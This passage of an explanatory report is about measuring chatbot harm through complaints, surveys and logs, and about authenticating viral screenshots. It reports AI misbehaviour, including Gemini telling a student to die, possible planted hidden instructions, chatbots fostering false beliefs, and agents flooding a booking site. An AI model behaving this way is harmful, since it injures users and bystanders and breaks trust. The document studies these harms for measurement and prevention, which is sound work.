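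The third fault came from new code for choosing the next word, which Anthropic deployed at about the same time. The code exposed a hidden compiler bug that could remove the most probable word from consideration. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the code from that model on September 4. It then noticed user reports about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and withdrew the code from that model on September 12. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there as a precaution. Anthropic does not report what share of requests the second or third fault affected.

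Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. The reporting equation makes this delay unsurprising. If an affected request is four times as likely as any other to draw a complaint, as in the earlier thumbs-down example, a fault in 0.8% of requests raises total complaints by 2.4%, and a fault in 16% raises them by 48%. The factor of four is invented, and nobody outside Anthropic can replace it with a real one because the company didn't publish complaint counts. But with any similar factor, the fault could run for weeks before the total looked unusual.

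Negative reports spiked on August 29, the day of the traffic change. Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two because the change seemed routine and the complaints conflicted. Some users had serious problems while others had none, and the symptoms differed by model and platform. The company's standard tests also missed the fault, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Engineers couldn't freely inspect the faulty exchanges either, because privacy controls restrict when they can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback.

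The incident's apparent scale depends on whether one counts requests or users. In its status log of September 9, Anthropic said that the first fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. It later reported in its postmortem that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Both statements can be true, because if 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, a user who sends 45 of them has about a 30% chance of being affected at least once.

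The real errors were clustered, because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its follow-up messages usually went there too. They therefore affected fewer people than the same number of random errors would have, but affected each of them much more. Those people were probably the most likely to complain, and anyone judging from their complaints would have estimated a failure rate far higher than 0.8%.

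Harmful behavior would usually be harder to spot through complaints than these faults were. Developers dislike broken code and tend to notice it, and they knew where to complain. Once Anthropic had found the first fault, it could also count the misrouted requests from a record of which server had handled each one, but no comparable record shows whether a reply was flattering or manipulative.

### Similar complaints, different causes

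Anthropic had a comparable episode in the spring of 2026. On March 4, it reduced how long the model in Claude Code would reason by default, and it reversed the change on April 7. A bug introduced on March 26 discarded earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and it lasted until April 10. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the tool worse at coding, and withdrew it four days later. Anthropic again found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and at first neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. This time it did not publish what share of requests or users were affected.

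Willison (2026), commenting on *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the high volume of complaints was based on real problems. Anthropic's account supports him, but it doesn't show whether the volume was proportionate to the problems. The timing makes this hard to judge. When Fortune published Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on April 14, the first two faults were over and the third hadn't started, by Anthropic's dates. A complaint that arrived that day must have concerned an earlier session, a copy of the program that the user hadn't updated, or something Anthropic never identified.

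In the Codex investigation, by contrast, public complaints had risen for weeks, but the engineers found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. They found several small ones, including a bug that affected less than 0.25% of sessions and could make the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. They also found that more sessions were running long enough for the model to summarize and discard its earlier context, which made its work less accurate. Tibo doesn't dismiss the complaints, and a week of searching can't rule out a large fault. Still, someone who saw only the rising complaints about Codex and Claude could not have told which company had a fault that had reached 16% of requests.

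A complaint can also lead to a proper count, even if users described the problem in other terms. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with users who found ChatGPT oddly overfamiliar after the release of GPT-5.1. The company checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal habits and found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. After a later model made the habit more obvious, OpenAI found that answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as other answers. None of these figures depends on how many people complained. However, the goblins were a quirk rather than a harm, and counting a word is much easier than recognizing manipulation.

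### How many drug reactions go unreported

The standard review of underreporting in drug safety is Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), which covers 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the reactions found through intensive monitoring with those reported to an official system. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

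The median implies about 17 cases per report, but using that figure as a multiplier is risky because the studies vary so widely. One hundred reports would represent about 560 cases if 82% of cases go unreported and 5,000 if 98% do, and half of the studies fall outside that range.

Serious drug reactions aren't reliably reported more often than others. In general practice, median under-reporting was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospital studies it was 95% even for serious reactions. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin detach from the body, is very hard to miss. Yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national program. Staff at one Australian center had reported the cases of 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, so the reporting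 rate evidently depends heavily on the institution. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that found a strong link between reporting and what staff know and think about it.

Newer data haven't produced a single rate that analysts can apply everywhere. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* still lists the unknown extent of under-reporting as a major limitation. It also describes growth in the European Union's database that seems to come mainly from non-serious reports by patients and other laypeople, more of whom could report, or felt they should, after a change in the law.

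None of these percentages should be applied to chatbots. Many drug reports come from professionals who have examined the patient, and side effects such as rashes are visible. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced of something false may be pleased with the answer and not complain, and there may be no doctor to report the harm, so the reporting rate could be far below 6%. It could be higher than 6% for broken code that users can report with one click. Surveys that ask people about harm they never reported may be a better guide.

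A chatbot company with logs can at least establish that its model wrote a particular sentence. That is a large advantage over doctors, who often can't tell whether a drug caused a particular event. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a trial in which investigators, who didn't know which patients had received the drug, attributed five deaths to the treatment, although three of those patients had been taking a placebo. If the claim is that a conversation caused a breakdown, the company has much the same difficulty as the doctors in establishing the cause.

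### When publicity produces the reports

Reporting rates can also change partway through an incident. *Estimating the extent of reporting to FDA* examines rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, in people taking statins to lower their cholesterol. It estimates the number of cases by multiplying the rate of hospital cases in a population study by national statin use, then compares this estimate with the number of cases reported to FDA. For the statin cerivastatin, an estimated 14.8% of cases were reported to FDA before a warning letter went out to doctors, and 35.0% afterward. Reports would therefore have risen 2.4-fold even if the number of patients harmed had stayed the same.

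Television coverage may increase reports more than newspaper coverage does. New Zealand's reporting center had averaged 6 reports a month about a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* found that the monthly average rose to 25.5 after newspaper stories about side effects and to about 79 during four months of television coverage. Some of the extra reports may describe real symptoms brought on by the coverage, since people who expect a side effect can start to feel one (the nocebo effect). Something roughly similar happens with chatbots when curious users see a viral post and try to provoke the same answer. Their conversations will pass the check against the logs, but an analyst should count them separately because they wouldn't have happened without the post.

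Publicity doesn't always have this effect, and the largest comparison found no general pattern. Hoffman and colleagues looked at FDA alerts about 100 drugs. For 43 of them, they could also measure reports around a sham alert, an arbitrary date five quarters before the real one. Reports rose by at least half for seven drugs in the two quarters after the real alert, and for seven drugs after the sham. They did find that alerts clearly stimulated reporting for a few drugs. Four of the five researchers worked for a company with its own platform for analyzing these reports, so they had some interest in the data being sound.

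The control also has a weakness in the year-long comparison, where the year after the sham alert is the year before the real one. If reports were already rising and helped prompt the real alert, the count would rise after the sham alert too, hiding some of the real alert's effect. The results for the specific side effects named in the alerts fit this explanation, since their median count rose by 59% after the sham alert and fell by 5% after the real one.

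Other studies are mixed. Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, examined 11 substances that European regulators had put on a list for closer monitoring. They found no immediate jump in reports for any of them, but did find a gradual rise. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting* (2020) compared 412,901 reports with the volume of lawyers' advertisements, news coverage, Google searches and FDA actions. According to Schachtman Law's summary, *Lawsuit Industry Advertising Indirectly Stimulates Adverse Event Reporting*, reports tracked the searches and the FDA actions but not the advertisements. People with symptoms also search for them, so the link with searches doesn't prove that attention came before the reports.

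Most official alerts are routine notices that the public never hears about, so a chatbot scandal that fills the news for a week probably has more in common with the New Zealand case. Such a scandal could also increase complaints about competing chatbots. The methods guide on spontaneous reports mentions a "ripple effect", in which attention to one drug raises reports about others in its class, as happened with other statins after cerivastatin's withdrawal.

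The invented figures below show how this can reverse a trend. A company is gradually fixing a harmful behavior. In weeks 1 and 2, one harmful conversation in 1,000 leads to a ticket in the same week. A newspaper reports the behavior at the start of week 3, and from then on one new harmful conversation in 200 leads to a ticket. Some users from weeks 1 and 2 also reread their old conversations and complain.

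| Week | Harmful conversations | Tickets about the same week | Late tickets about weeks 1 and 2 | Tickets by date of arrival | Tickets by date of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 16,000 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 50 | 36 | 86 | 50 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 30 | 72 | 102 | 30 |

Harmful conversations fall by 70%, but the number of tickets arriving each week rises fivefold, so a manager watching the help desk would think the fix had failed. Sorting the same 224 tickets by the date of the output rather than the date of arrival gives counts of 80, 64, 50 and 30, which at least shows a decline.

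Sorting tickets by date of output works only because many early users went back and complained. If none had, the counts would be 20, 16, 50 and 30, and the problem would still seem to have tripled in week 3. The date of the newspaper story would help in that case, because tickets fell both before it (from 20 to 16) and after it (from 50 to 30) and rose only when it came out. The second decline is weaker evidence than the first that the problem was shrinking, because tickets would also fall if readers were losing interest. To distinguish a real decline from a loss of interest, the company would have to check a random sample of conversations from weeks 3 and 4.

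## Allowing for harmed users who stay silent

A reporting rate averages over everyone the harmful behavior affected, so it can hide large differences between them. Suppose 18,000 of the 20,000 harmful conversations in the running example did mild harm and 2,000 did severe harm, and that users report 2% of the mild cases but only 0.2% of the severe ones. The company would get 360 reports of mild harm and four of severe harm. Severe cases would make up 10% of the harmful conversations but about 1% of the reports. If severe cases doubled to 4,000 while mild cases fell to 16,000, total reports would drop from 364 to 328, and a manager might mistake that for a 10% improvement.

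These rates are invented, and severity can also make people more likely to report, as it did with drug reactions in general practice. But some things that make a harm severe, such as illness or dependence on the product, also keep people from reporting it.

### Why people don't report

Some users don't see the output as harmful. Claude users who adopted distorted beliefs, for example, tended to rate those conversations highly. Outsiders can miss harm too. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Bejar (2023) says he learned while running user protection at Facebook that content looked harmless to staff in half of the cases that teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences. A reviewer who reads one polite chatbot reply may likewise miss why it hurt the user.

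Other users know that something went wrong but are ashamed of what the conversation reveals. The best figures on this come from a survey of children about other people's behavior online. Thorn, a US child-protection nonprofit, surveyed 1,003 minors aged 9 to 17 in November and December 2025 for *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). Of those who had experienced an online sexual interaction, such as a request for a nude image, 20% had not turned to anyone for support. Asked why, 45% of this group said they felt embarrassed and worried about being judged, and 22% said they felt at least partly to blame. The share citing embarrassment had risen by 28 percentage points since 2020, but the trend is uncertain because the group is small (probably a little over 50 children).

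Shame may be a bigger obstacle with chatbots. A child who reports a stranger's message mostly shows what the stranger wrote, but half of a chatbot transcript is the user's own words. In the same survey, 11% of the minors who had used a chatbot said they had done so for flirty, romantic or sexual conversations. If such a conversation turned abusive, reporting it would mean handing over the whole exchange, and the company might blame the user, as one developer blamed companion-app users for prompting the behavior.

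People who depend on a product have another reason to keep quiet. In Thorn's silent group, 14% worried about not being allowed to use a platform. This fear can be realistic, because a report could expose that a minor had joined too young. Of all the minors surveyed, 47% had used a service before they were old enough, most of them by lying about their age. An adult who is attached to a companion character might fear that a complaint would make the company change or remove it. The product may also be where the user goes for help. Among minors who had used a chatbot, 31% had asked one for help or support over something scary or confusing that had happened to them. Those who had experienced an online sexual interaction were twice as likely to seek a chatbot's help as those who had experienced bullying (Thorn, 2026).

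People may also fear that someone with power over them will find out. In the silent group, 32% worried about getting into trouble with their family and 13% about the police getting involved. An adult might fear an employer. A worker who pasted confidential files into a chatbot and got disastrous advice can't send in the transcript without revealing that he shared them. His decision to report may depend more on who he thinks will read the complaint than on how much harm the advice did.

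Many people don't report harm because they expect no help. A 10-year-old girl told Thorn that she would rather block someone because "reporting may not do anything for you." Her doubts are reasonable, since Thorn found that about half of the minors who had blocked or reported a user said the person tried to contact them again. A company that ignores early complaints may also discourage later ones, lowering the reporting rate for the rest of the incident.

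Finally, some users can't report because they are too ill or have died. Someone in a psychotic episode may be in a hospital without a phone, and may need months to recover. If a user dies, nobody will report the conversation unless someone else can open the account. Surveys don't solve this problem. For example, the US National Crime Victimization Survey leaves homicide out of its violent crime figures because it relies on interviews with victims.

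### People with no button to press

Reporting tools are usually designed for a harmed person who has an account and can point to a conversation. Suppose a chatbot encourages a woman to stop taking her psychiatric medicine. Her husband sees her change, but he can't flag the chatbot's reply and may not know which product she uses. If he writes to the help desk, privacy rules may prevent staff from discussing her account with him. He may also be wrong about the cause, and staff can't check without seeing the conversation.

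A person depicted in a generated sexual image may never learn that it exists. The user who made it got what he wanted, so user ratings and tickets will almost never reveal the harm. Such images may spread widely without the subject's agreement. In Thorn's survey, 16% of minors said that someone had sent or shown them a nude image of a schoolmate or another young person they knew of, without that person's knowledge. Subjects who find out may expect little sympathy. When Thorn asked who is to blame if a nude image gets out, 35% of minors put all or most of the blame on the person in it. That question wasn't specific to generated images, and people may judge the subject of a fake less harshly.

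Organizations may also fail to report harm from agents, AI systems that take actions such as sending emails or running code. If an agent fills a clinic's booking site with false appointments, the staff may blame the strange traffic on a prankster or a broken script. Even if they suspect an agent, they may not know which company runs the model behind it. A firm may also prefer to keep a security breach private.

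A count of conversations or users leaves out people who were harmed by someone else's use of the AI. If one user makes sexual images of 30 classmates in a single conversation, the count is one conversation and one user, but 30 other people are harmed. Anyone estimating the scale of an incident should therefore count these people separately, and say so if nobody has looked for them.

### Instagram's survey and its reports

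Instagram provides one of the clearest comparisons between what users experience and what they report. Bejar returned there as a consultant from 2019 to 2021. *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2023) includes an email he sent in October 2021 to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of the parent company. Bejar wrote that 51% of Instagram users had had a bad or harmful experience in the previous seven days, that 1% of those users reported it, and that 2% of those who reported it got the content taken down. Out of every million users, that would be 510,000 who had a bad experience, 5,100 who reported it, and about 100 who got the content taken down. He repeated the figures in his Senate testimony two years later.

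The 51% closely matches the result of an internal survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). The survey covered almost 240,000 users, according to CCDH's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by a group that campaigns against online hate. Slides by Instagram (2024), which became a court exhibit, show that researchers took a random sample of users in June and July 2021 and asked each about five issues, drawn at random from a list of 22. They found that 51.6% had experienced at least one of their five issues in the past week. Nobody was asked about all 22, so the share who had experienced at least one of them would have been higher.

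But the list mixed serious harms, such as bullying and unwanted sexual advances, with annoyances, such as seeing too many ads, the app crashing, and feeling that too few people saw one's posts. Nobody would report a piece of content because the app had crashed. The 1% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people report harm, and Bejar doesn't explain in his email how he arrived at it. If only a tenth of the people counted had suffered something harmful, and all the reports came from them, the reporting rate for harm would be 10% rather than 1%. Nine in ten harmed users would still be missing from the reports.

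The survey also found that people most often blocked or muted the account instead, and that closing the app was the second most common response. Changing privacy settings was the least common response overall, followed by talking to a parent or close friend. A chatbot user has no other person to block. If she closes the app and never returns, the company records that it lost a customer but not that she was harmed.

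Surveys have errors too, and a wrong denominator nearly doubled one of the most quoted figures from this one. Bejar wrote in his email that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. The researchers later revised this to 13%. According to Bejar's notes, the first figure was a share of the teenagers who had reported some bad experience, not of all teenagers. In the slides, that group was 54.1% of 13- to 15-year-olds, and 54.1% of 24.4% is about 13%. Before quoting a survey figure, it helps to check which respondents got the question.

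Two valid figures can also look contradictory because they use different definitions or denominators. Social Media Today describes a complaint, filed on behalf of 33 states, that contrasts two of Meta's numbers. The company said publicly that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 content views contained hate speech, while 19.3% of Instagram users in an internal survey said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination. Part of the gap exists because users define hate speech more broadly than the company's rules do. The rest may exist because the first figure counts views and the second counts users, much like the difference between requests and users in Claude's routing fault. If hate speech were spread evenly, a user would need only about 200 views to have a 19% chance of seeing some.

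### How silent cases surface later

Some cases are discovered when a relative finds the conversations, usually after the user's behavior has changed enough to alarm the family, or after a death. The relative also needs access to the device or account. Cases found this way will overrepresent people who live with family and leave their devices unlocked. Users who live alone or hide their use from their household are more likely to stay uncounted.

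Lawsuits can take months to appear. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son that February, and the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after he died. A family needs a lawyer who thinks the case is worth bringing, so lawsuits are more likely when the harm is grave, transcripts survive and the defendant has money. A thousand people who each lost a month's sleep over a chatbot's claims would probably never appear in court. A complaint also gives only one side's account, and the company may dispute that the chatbot caused the harm.

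Court cases can, however, make public data that cover far more people than the plaintiffs. Instagram's survey slides entered the court record in January 2024, two and a half years after the survey. That is far too late for someone who has to estimate the scale of an incident within days, but such data can show whether the early estimates were accurate.

Clinicians see people who never contact a help desk. But a case reaches a medical journal only if the patient gets care, someone asks about chatbots, and the clinician finds time to write it up, usually with the patient's consent. Journals also have more reason to publish the first striking case than the fiftieth ordinary one. A clinic could learn more by asking every new patient the same question about chatbot use. The result would be a share of that clinic's patients, and converting it into a share of a chatbot's users would require knowing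 how many affected users seek treatment.

Support groups mostly attract people who already believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. A user who still trusts the chatbot has no reason to join, so members are likely to be relatives or people who have at least partly recovered. Their stories, like the 185 accounts of mental health harm mentioned earlier, can show how a harm develops and why people waited to speak, but they can't show how many others have still not spoken.

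These routes overlap. One family might join a support group, talk to a newspaper and file a lawsuit, and a case report might also describe their relative anonymously. Adding up the four sources would count that person four times. The delays also distort trends. If a typical case takes six months to surface, a count made three months after a faulty update will miss most of the cases the update caused, and the most recent months will look safer than they were.

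### When silence means that nothing happened

Some evidence suggests that people who say nothing may be fine. In Thorn's silent group, 31% said that the experience was not a big deal, though that was down 18 percentage points from 2020. Some crime victims also tell interviewers that an incident was too trivial to report. The great majority of conversations produce no report and contain no harm, so silence alone doesn't show that a user was harmed.

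Users may stay silent because they weren't harmed, or because they were harmed but are reluctant to say so. Silence alone doesn't show which. To find out, the company can ask a random sample of users who never complained whether they had a particular experience, and then check their answers against the logs with their permission. If the model had never behaved that way with any of them, their silence would be good news. If many had been through it and said they kept quiet out of fear or shame, the company would know that its report count was too low.

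That check against the logs is essential when a harm is rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 surveyed users had suffered the harm. If 1% of the others mistakenly answered "yes", they would add about 100 false cases, and the estimate would be six times the true number. The same error rate would hardly affect Instagram's 13% figure. People also misremember dates. Meta's surveys offered the answer "yes, but more than 7 days ago" so that respondents would not report an older experience as one from the past week.

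An experiment can test whether fear is suppressing reports. Suppose the company randomly gives a million users its ordinary form and another million a form that promises to hide their identity from the staff who read it. It verifies 40 reports from the first group and 120 from the second. About 80 harmed people in the first group probably kept quiet because of something the new form fixed. If both forms had brought in 40, there could still be silent victims, because the new form would not help people who were too ill to write or who didn't recognize the harm.

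A survey will miss users who don't recognize the harm, even if they answer honestly, so reviewers have to read a random sample of conversations and judge the replies themselves. In some cases the company could also ask users a few weeks later what happened next. Someone who at first praised the chatbot's advice about two medicines may change their mind after talking to a pharmacist. The company should ask users from ordinary conversations the same question for comparison, because some users will have had problems regardless of what the chatbot told them.

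A correction factor borrowed from a field that has already measured underreporting can't replace this work, because the available figures differ far too much. *Understanding and improving how children report online harm* (2025), a briefing from the British online-safety organization Internet Matters, found that 71% of children had experienced harm online and that 36% of those had reported it to the platform. In Thorn's survey, 53% of minors with an online sexual interaction had reported the user to the platform. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives the share of crime incidents that reached the police.

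| Source | Experience | Reported to | Share reported | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bejar, 2021 | Any bad experience on Instagram in a week | Instagram | 1% | 100 |
| Internet Matters, 2025 | Any online harm to a child | Platform | 36% | 2.8 |
| Thorn, 2025 | Online sexual interaction with a minor | Platform | 53% | 1.9 |
| Tapp and Coen, 2023 | Rape or sexual assault | Police | 46% | 2.2 |
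| Tapp and Coen, 2024 | Rape or sexual assault | Police | 24% | 4.2 |
| Tapp and Coen, 2024 | Robbery | Police | 73% | 1.4 |

With 400 valid tickets, the robbery figure would imply about 550 harmful conversations and the Instagram figure 40,000. There is no basis for judging which is closer for a chatbot incident, and the true number could be outside that range.

A multiplier may not hold even for the same offense a year later. By the crime survey's estimates, police heard about some 221,000 rapes and sexual assaults in 2023 and 132,000 in 2024, a fall of 40%. Yet the estimated total, reported or not, was 481,000 in 2023 and 561,000 in 2024, a difference that was not statistically significant. An analyst who applied the 2023 multiplier to the 2024 police reports would have estimated about 288,000 offenses, roughly half the survey's figure. The part of the 2024 sample used here was half the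 usual size, which makes these numbers less precise, but the fall in reporting was statistically significant. Over the same period, reporting of robberies rose from 42% to 73%.

Reporting also shifts over longer periods. *Three decades of NCVS data show a recent drop in reporting*, from ICPSR, a data archive at the University of Michigan, summarizes a study of sexual violence against women and girls over 30 years. Neither victims nor anyone else told the police about roughly 70% of incidents, and reporting fell by 12 percentage points in the latest period, 2018 to 2021. Even these surveys can correct only for people who didn't tell the police but were willing to tell an interviewer.

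### Making it safer to report

Thorn asked minors what would make them more likely to report someone who had made them feel unsafe. Anonymity was the most common answer, at 79%. Review by a human employee would encourage 71%, review by an independent organization 55%, and review by an AI program only 39%. These are stated intentions, and the children were thinking of other users rather than a chatbot. Still, some people may give up on complaining about a chatbot if an AI handles the complaints.

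If reports are fully anonymous, staff can't find the conversation, ask a follow-up question or recognize duplicates. A confidential channel may work better for many users. The user could choose which messages to attach, while the company replaces the account name with a case code and lets only a few people match the two. The company should tell users on the form exactly who will read the report. Some users won't trust the company whatever it promises, so an independent group should also be able to take reports and pass on the details the user has agreed to share.

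The company should also promise that reporting will not put the user's account at risk, and keep that promise. If the law or an immediate danger might force it to act on a report, it should say so before the user writes one. A teenager who has lied about her age needs to know whether she will lose her account, and a companion-app user needs to know whether a complaint could change the character. Letting people export their conversations before they report might also help, since some will fear losing them.

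The wording and the help on offer can matter as much as the promise. Bejar's team at Facebook replaced standard complaint categories with questions about what was happening, how the user felt and how strongly. The team tested the questions with teenagers, and users' answers led them to specific help. Among 13- and 14-year-olds, the share who completed the process rose from 11% to 82%. The new version also covered more kinds of problem, so the wording doesn't explain the whole increase. As with Codex's feedback command, the company should record the date of any such redesign.

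People who aren't users need separate reporting channels that don't require an account. A relative should be able to describe a concern without proving access to the conversation. Someone depicted in an image needs a way to get it removed without posting it again or explaining it to several departments. An organization can usefully report the times, network addresses and actions of the suspected agent, which the company can compare with its own logs. Staff should count these reports separately from users' reports, and link them when they concern the same event.

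A company that waits for reports will still miss people who can't or won't make them. If a review of random conversations turns up users who may be in trouble, the company can contact some of them, but a careless message could do harm. A notification that mentions suicide or sexual content could appear on a phone the family shares. A user who believes the chatbot has chosen him for a secret mission might read an email from its maker as proof. Clinicians should help write the message, which should be discreet and offer help before it asks for information. Bejar's team found that the best way to measure its support was to ask people whether they had got help with what they needed.

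The company should choose whom to contact at random from the cases it has found, except where someone seems to be in immediate danger. It should also record who doesn't answer. Suppose it writes to 200 people and 60 reply, 12 of whom describe lasting harm. That is 20% of those who replied, but the share for all 200 could be from 6%, if none of the 140 who didn't reply suffered lasting harm, to 76%, if all of them did.

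## Checking whether a screenshot is genuine and complete

Many harmed users tell nobody, but some publish the conversation, and a few of their screenshots reach millions of people. Before counting such a post as a case, an analyst needs to know whether the AI produced the text and what the user did to get it. The analyst can't determine either from the image alone. Anyone can use a browser's built-in tools to change the words on a chatbot's web page and then take a sharp screenshot of the result.

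### Four ways a post can mislead

A screenshot can be fabricated to show an output that the AI never produced. In April 2026, posts on LinkedIn and Instagram claimed that McDonald's customer-service assistant would debug computer programs for free. Fast Company reported that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof, so they were only one piece of evidence. An unnamed source told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no sign of the exploit and that the images were probably fraudulent. A news summary by Grok, xAI's chatbot, presented the users' tests as fact and put the story's views at 1.6 million.

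A context-stripped screenshot shows a genuine output but leaves out the prompts or settings that led to it. In *Google Gemini's AI image sparks debate*, Gupta describes a picture of an Indian street with potholes, garbage and political hoardings. The man who posted it said Google's chatbot Gemini had drawn it from a short request for a busy street in North India. A commenter accused him of also asking for the haze, the potholes and the political banners. If he did, the picture is evidence only that Gemini follows instructions, not that it is prejudiced.

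With a misdescribed output, the text is genuine but the poster overstates what it shows. NDTV's *Every Night They Kill Versions Of Me* covers a screenshot in which a user asked Claude for its darkest secret and got a poetic reply about training that "killed" its less compliant versions. Nobody has independently verified the image, but similar prompts reportedly drew similar replies, so it may well be real. But asking for a dark secret invites a dramatic story, so the reply is poor evidence that Claude is self-aware.

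A staged post presents a person's words as the AI's own. In a Google advertisement from February 2025, Gemini appeared to write a product description for a Wisconsin cheese shop, including the false claim that Gouda makes up 50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption. Android Central's *Google's incorrect Gemini response was actually faked entirely for Super Bowl ad* relays The Verge's finding that the same text had been on the shop's website since at least 2020, years before Gemini existed. Critics had assumed that Gemini invented the figure, but the error was a person's, so counting the advertisement as an AI error would have been wrong.

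### Tracing the post and the conversation

The checks below start with tracing the post and end with testing the product, because an investigator who tests first may spend days on a prompt that the user never typed.

| Check | Who can do it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Find the earliest post | Anyone | Who made the claim first, and which later posts are copies |
| Get a share link or conversation identifier | The user, after which anyone can open the link | With a link, what text the operator has stored; with an identifier, which record to look up |
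| Match the text to the logs | The company, or an auditor it admits | Whether the model produced those words, and when |
| Compare the interface and model version | Anyone with dated images of the product | That an image is false, if it contains something that didn't exist yet |
| Recover earlier turns and hidden settings | The user and the company; others only with their help | Whether the user requested or arranged the output |
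| Try to reproduce the output | Anyone, if the product hasn't changed; otherwise the company | That the model can behave this way |

The earliest post is often the most complete, because people crop images as they pass them on. An investigator can look for it with a reverse image search, save a copy in case the poster deletes it, and ask the poster for the rest of the conversation. It also helps to know who the poster is. In March 2026, a post appeared to show Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-service assistant, answering coding questions. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) attributes the post to the chief executive of Docket, which it also lists among tools for testing such assistants. That is a reason to check the post carefully, though someone who tests assistants for a living is also likely to find real faults.

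A share link opens a stored copy of the conversation on the chatbot operator's own website. If the address is authentic, the investigator can rule out an edited image. But a link doesn't show why the user asked, and may not show every setting that affected the answer. Suppose a user saves an instruction telling the chatbot to threaten him whenever he mentions a rival product, then opens a new conversation, mentions the rival in an innocent question and shares the result. The stored copy is accurate, but a reader who can't see the saved instruction would think the chatbot made the threat unprompted.

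In November 2024, a Michigan student was using Gemini for homework about aging adults when it told him that he was a burden on society and should die. TechRadar's *Did Google's Gemini AI spontaneously threaten a user?* says his sister posted the chat log and the story on Reddit. Some readers doubted it. MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die* mentions suspicions that someone had edited the conversation or planted hidden instructions through a Gem, a customized version of Gemini. It also suggests that the chatbot might have read something in a Google Docs file.

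Google then confirmed that Gemini had produced the message, telling CBS News that it violated company policies and that Google had acted to prevent similar responses (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 845* also lists the share link, so the readers who suspected an edited conversation were wrong. It is less certain whether hidden instructions played a part. The student denied provoking the message, but the transcript alone can't settle this, and Google didn't answer CBS's questions about whether a user could manipulate Gemini into such a reply.

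Google also described the message as apparently an isolated incident, according to Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*. Authenticating one conversation can't support that claim about scale, and neither can more screenshots from the same conversation. PPC Land, relying on social media posts, reports that several users verified the exchange and that Gemini became hostile again when a user replied, "But I don't want to." Some chatbots let readers continue a shared conversation from where it stopped. If that happened here, the new replies came from the same unusual context as the one the student received and shouldn't count as independent cases.

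### Matching the logs and recovering the settings

If the company has a conversation identifier, it can look up the record directly. Otherwise, staff can search the logs from the days before the earliest post for a distinctive phrase in the screenshot. A match proves that the model produced the text. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the screenshot is fake, since the user may have deleted the conversation or the company may keep its logs only briefly. The assistant may also run on a supplier's systems. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* says that Pepper uses another company's software, so a thorough search might have to include that company's records. Before reporting that they found nothing, staff should test the search on a conversation they know took place.

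A journalist without access to the logs can ask the user to open the conversation in front of them, reload the page and scroll through it from the beginning. If someone has edited the page in a browser, reloading normally restores the stored text. The user may also be able to download the account's data, which gives the journalist a second copy to compare, though a forger could alter that file too.

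Interface details are more useful for spotting careless fakes than for confirming that a screenshot is genuine. A screenshot that names a model released a month after its supposed date is false. But a screenshot with every button and font right may still be an edited copy of a real page. Missing buttons also prove little, because a genuine phone screenshot can lack feedback icons that the product shows only on its website.

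The investigator should then try to recover the full input behind the model's reply. Besides earlier turns and uploaded files, this can include custom instructions (standing requests the user has saved), memory (notes the chatbot keeps from previous conversations) and the system prompt (instructions the operator adds to each conversation, usually hidden from the user). The user can show the custom instructions and memory, although either may have changed since the reply.

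Usually only the company can say what the system prompt was when a screenshot was taken, and the prompt may have changed soon afterward. During the GPT-4o incident, anyone who tried on Monday to reproduce a screenshot from Saturday was testing the model with a different system prompt.

A case that involved a leading prompt can still be useful evidence. If a user has to insist five times before a chatbot approves a dangerous combination of medicines, the chatbot still has a fault, but a different one from approving the combination at the first question. The analyst should count the two separately, because far more people ask once than insist five times.

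### When nobody can reproduce the output

Reproducing the behavior shows that the model can behave this way, but it doesn't authenticate the original screenshot, since a forger can imitate a real fault. Failing to reproduce it is weak evidence of forgery because chatbot output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer many times and a harmful one once.

A short calculation shows how weak it is. If a prompt produces the harmful behavior with probability p on each try, the chance that n independent tries all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

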